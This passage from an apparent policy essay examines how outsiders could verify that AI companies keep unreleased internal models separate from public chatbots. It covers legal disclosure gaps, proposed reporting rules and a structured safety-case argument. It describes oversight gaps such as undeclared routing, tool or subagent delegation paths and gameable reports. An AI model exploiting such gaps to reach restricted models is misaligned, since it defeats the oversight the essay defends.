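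Legal protection may not be enough to get employees to speak up. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account, and outsiders can't tell who is right. But employees who believe the account may keep quiet, so a lack of whistleblowers is poor evidence that a separation is intact.

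### What a company tells investors

Anthropic's six-week training delay shows how hard it is to verify that something did not happen. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic is therefore the only source for both the plan and the delay, just as a company that says its chatbot never called a certain model is the only source for that claim.

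One reason to give Anthropic's account more weight than an ordinary blog post is that the company had already disclosed in its S-1, on 26 October, that it was delaying the training of a new base model "for more than a month". Companies file an S-1 before selling shares to the American public, and a false statement in one carries legal risk. Tech Trenches, although hostile to the company, concludes from the filing that Anthropic probably did move something.

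A company could make its claim of separation more credible by putting it in its filings, where it would face the same risk if the claim were false. The wording would have to be exact, because a statement that a chatbot "does not rely on" an unreleased model could be true even if that model answers one request in 10,000. Investors care mainly about money, so a small hidden link might never lead to a lawsuit unless it caused harm or embarrassment.

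With little effort, Anthropic could have made the delay easier to confirm by giving an outside body a hash of its training schedule in the summer and showing the schedule later. This would have proved that the November date was in the plan before the delay, though not that Anthropic would have kept to it. Tech Trenches also complains that Anthropic publishes no log of which jobs used a new model during its 14-day wait. A separation audit requires a log of calls to the held-back model, and that log would address this complaint as well.

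### What the law makes companies disclose

California, New York and the European Union all have rules that cover internal use to some extent. Kwon and Casper compared them in January 2026.

| Rules | What they require on internal use | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A public framework that covers catastrophic risk from internal use; confidential quarterly summaries; incident reports, normally within 15 days | No register of the developers it covers; no independent check |
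| New York's RAISE Act | Nearly the same framework and summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; registration of large developers every two years | The register doesn't list internal models; no independent check |
| The EU's AI Act and code of practice | A general description of safety processes; reports of serious incidents throughout a model's life | For models used only internally, regulators mostly don't get the detailed reports that apply when a model goes on the market |

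As Kwon and Casper describe these rules, none requires a company to state whether a public chatbot can reach an unreleased model. The EU code does require detailed model reports that describe how the company has used a model, including to develop other models, so a report on the held-back model could reveal that it helped train the chatbot. But the company normally owes that report when it puts the held-back model on the market, and by then it is no longer holding the model back.

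One of the three gaps Kwon and Casper identify is unclear scope. The California and New York laws require a company to review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" internally, but neither defines the word. Another gap is that the rules are written for a product that stays the same between assessments. A company could assess a model in January and change it every day in February without any single change being large enough to trigger a new disclosure. For decoupling, connecting one new tool to the chatbot might be such a change.

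The remaining gap is that regulators must already know a model exists before they can demand details about it. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials request code, training data and weights, but they would have no sign of a model that never leaves the company. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data as it comes in.

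#### The disclosures proposed in April 2026

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, try to fill in what the laws leave vague. They propose questions about the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of models that do important work inside a company. Two of these bear directly on decoupling, namely whether the company's internal models are related to its public ones, for instance through distillation, and how far their abilities differ in areas such as hacking. The company would also say roughly how many employees have access to the internal models.

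Charnock and colleagues prioritise four disclosures that they think would place little burden on companies: the difference in abilities, the safeguards, the worrying behaviours that the company monitors and how it plans to respond, and the share of changes to its training process that a human expert reviews. The question about distillation isn't among the four, but it should be for decoupling, because a model keeps the effects of its training after any connection is removed. The list should also include a question about which public products, including their tools and subagents, can send requests to an internal model.

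They recommend a report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's use of its internal models changes significantly. The second condition is important for short holds such as Google's 13-day hold on Gemini 4 Argon, which could have started and finished between two quarterly reports.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would find such reports hard to verify, but argue that companies have little incentive to mislead, since regulators could later use the written record against them. thezvi is more doubtful, worries that a company could game almost any required risk report, and points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps another for its own policy. Keeping two documents shows that a company can satisfy a legal requirement without changing how it makes decisions, though it isn't evidence of deception. The written record deters lying only if someone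 might later compare it with the company's logs.

### The complete argument as a tree of claims

A company could present all this evidence as a structured argument, much like the safety cases that OpenAI now uses. The main claim is that, until the held-back model passes its review, users of the public chatbot can't draw on it except through training links that the company has declared. Six claims support it, and each depends on narrower ones:

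- **Identity.** The lighter model answers the public.
  - The company has committed to one set of weights.
  - Every public server runs those weights.
- **No routing.** No user's request goes to the held-back model.
  - No list of permitted models includes it, even for backups and trials.
  - The accounts explain every request.
- **No delegation.** The chatbot can't get help from it.
  - No path through tools, subagents or shared services leads to it.
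  - No public system holds a key that its servers accept.
- **Declared training links.** The company has named every use of the held-back model in training the lighter one.
  - Its records cover examples, grades and the selection of data.
  - Someone has tested the lighter model for faults that reviewers found in the stronger one.
- **Measured gap.** The lighter model lacks the abilities that justify the hold.
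  - Testers gave both models the same tasks, tools and budget.
  - They repeated the tests after each update.
- **Enforced hold.** The separation lasts until the review is complete.
  - The company published the test and named who decides before it knew the result.
  - Nobody on the product team can open access alone.

Some of the evidence already exists, though no company has assembled it for a public chatbot.

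| Claim | Evidence available today | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Statistical tests; attestation and re-running on smaller systems | A trusted copy of the lighter model in an independent tester's hands |
| No routing | Model labels and published fallback lists | Request counts that an outsider has matched |
| No delegation | Companies' descriptions of their access controls | A map of connections, and a team that has tried to get through |
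| Declared training links | General statements about synthetic data | The names of the models that wrote, graded or chose the data |
| Measured gap | Outside tests of some unreleased models | A comparison of both models at their best in each dangerous field |
| Enforced hold | Cancelled or delayed releases; statements to investors | A pass mark published in advance, and a log of changes to access |

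All six claims have to be true, which makes the whole argument weaker than any of its parts. If an evaluator is 95% sure of each claim and their errors are independent, the chance that all six are true is

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74.

To be 95% sure of the whole claim, the evaluator would need to be about 99% sure of each part. Errors may not be independent, since one badly kept log could undermine both the routing and the delegation claims. So the evaluator should look for separate sources of evidence, such as a hardware meter as well as a software log.

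The failures also differ in their consequences. An undeclared route to the held-back model disproves the main claim. If the lighter model is nearly as capable at hacking, the separation may be real, but holding back the stronger model protects very little. An undeclared training link is the hardest to fix, because the company may have to retrain the lighter model.

The argument also goes out of date. Adding a search tool means the claim about delegation has to be checked again, and updating the lighter model means the same for the claims about identity, training and the gap. Charnock and colleagues discuss a proposal that companies update their reports whenever a change invalidates the safety case they last published. Under that rule, a company would have to list in advance which changes affect which claims, and have an evaluator check the affected claims before the change reaches users.
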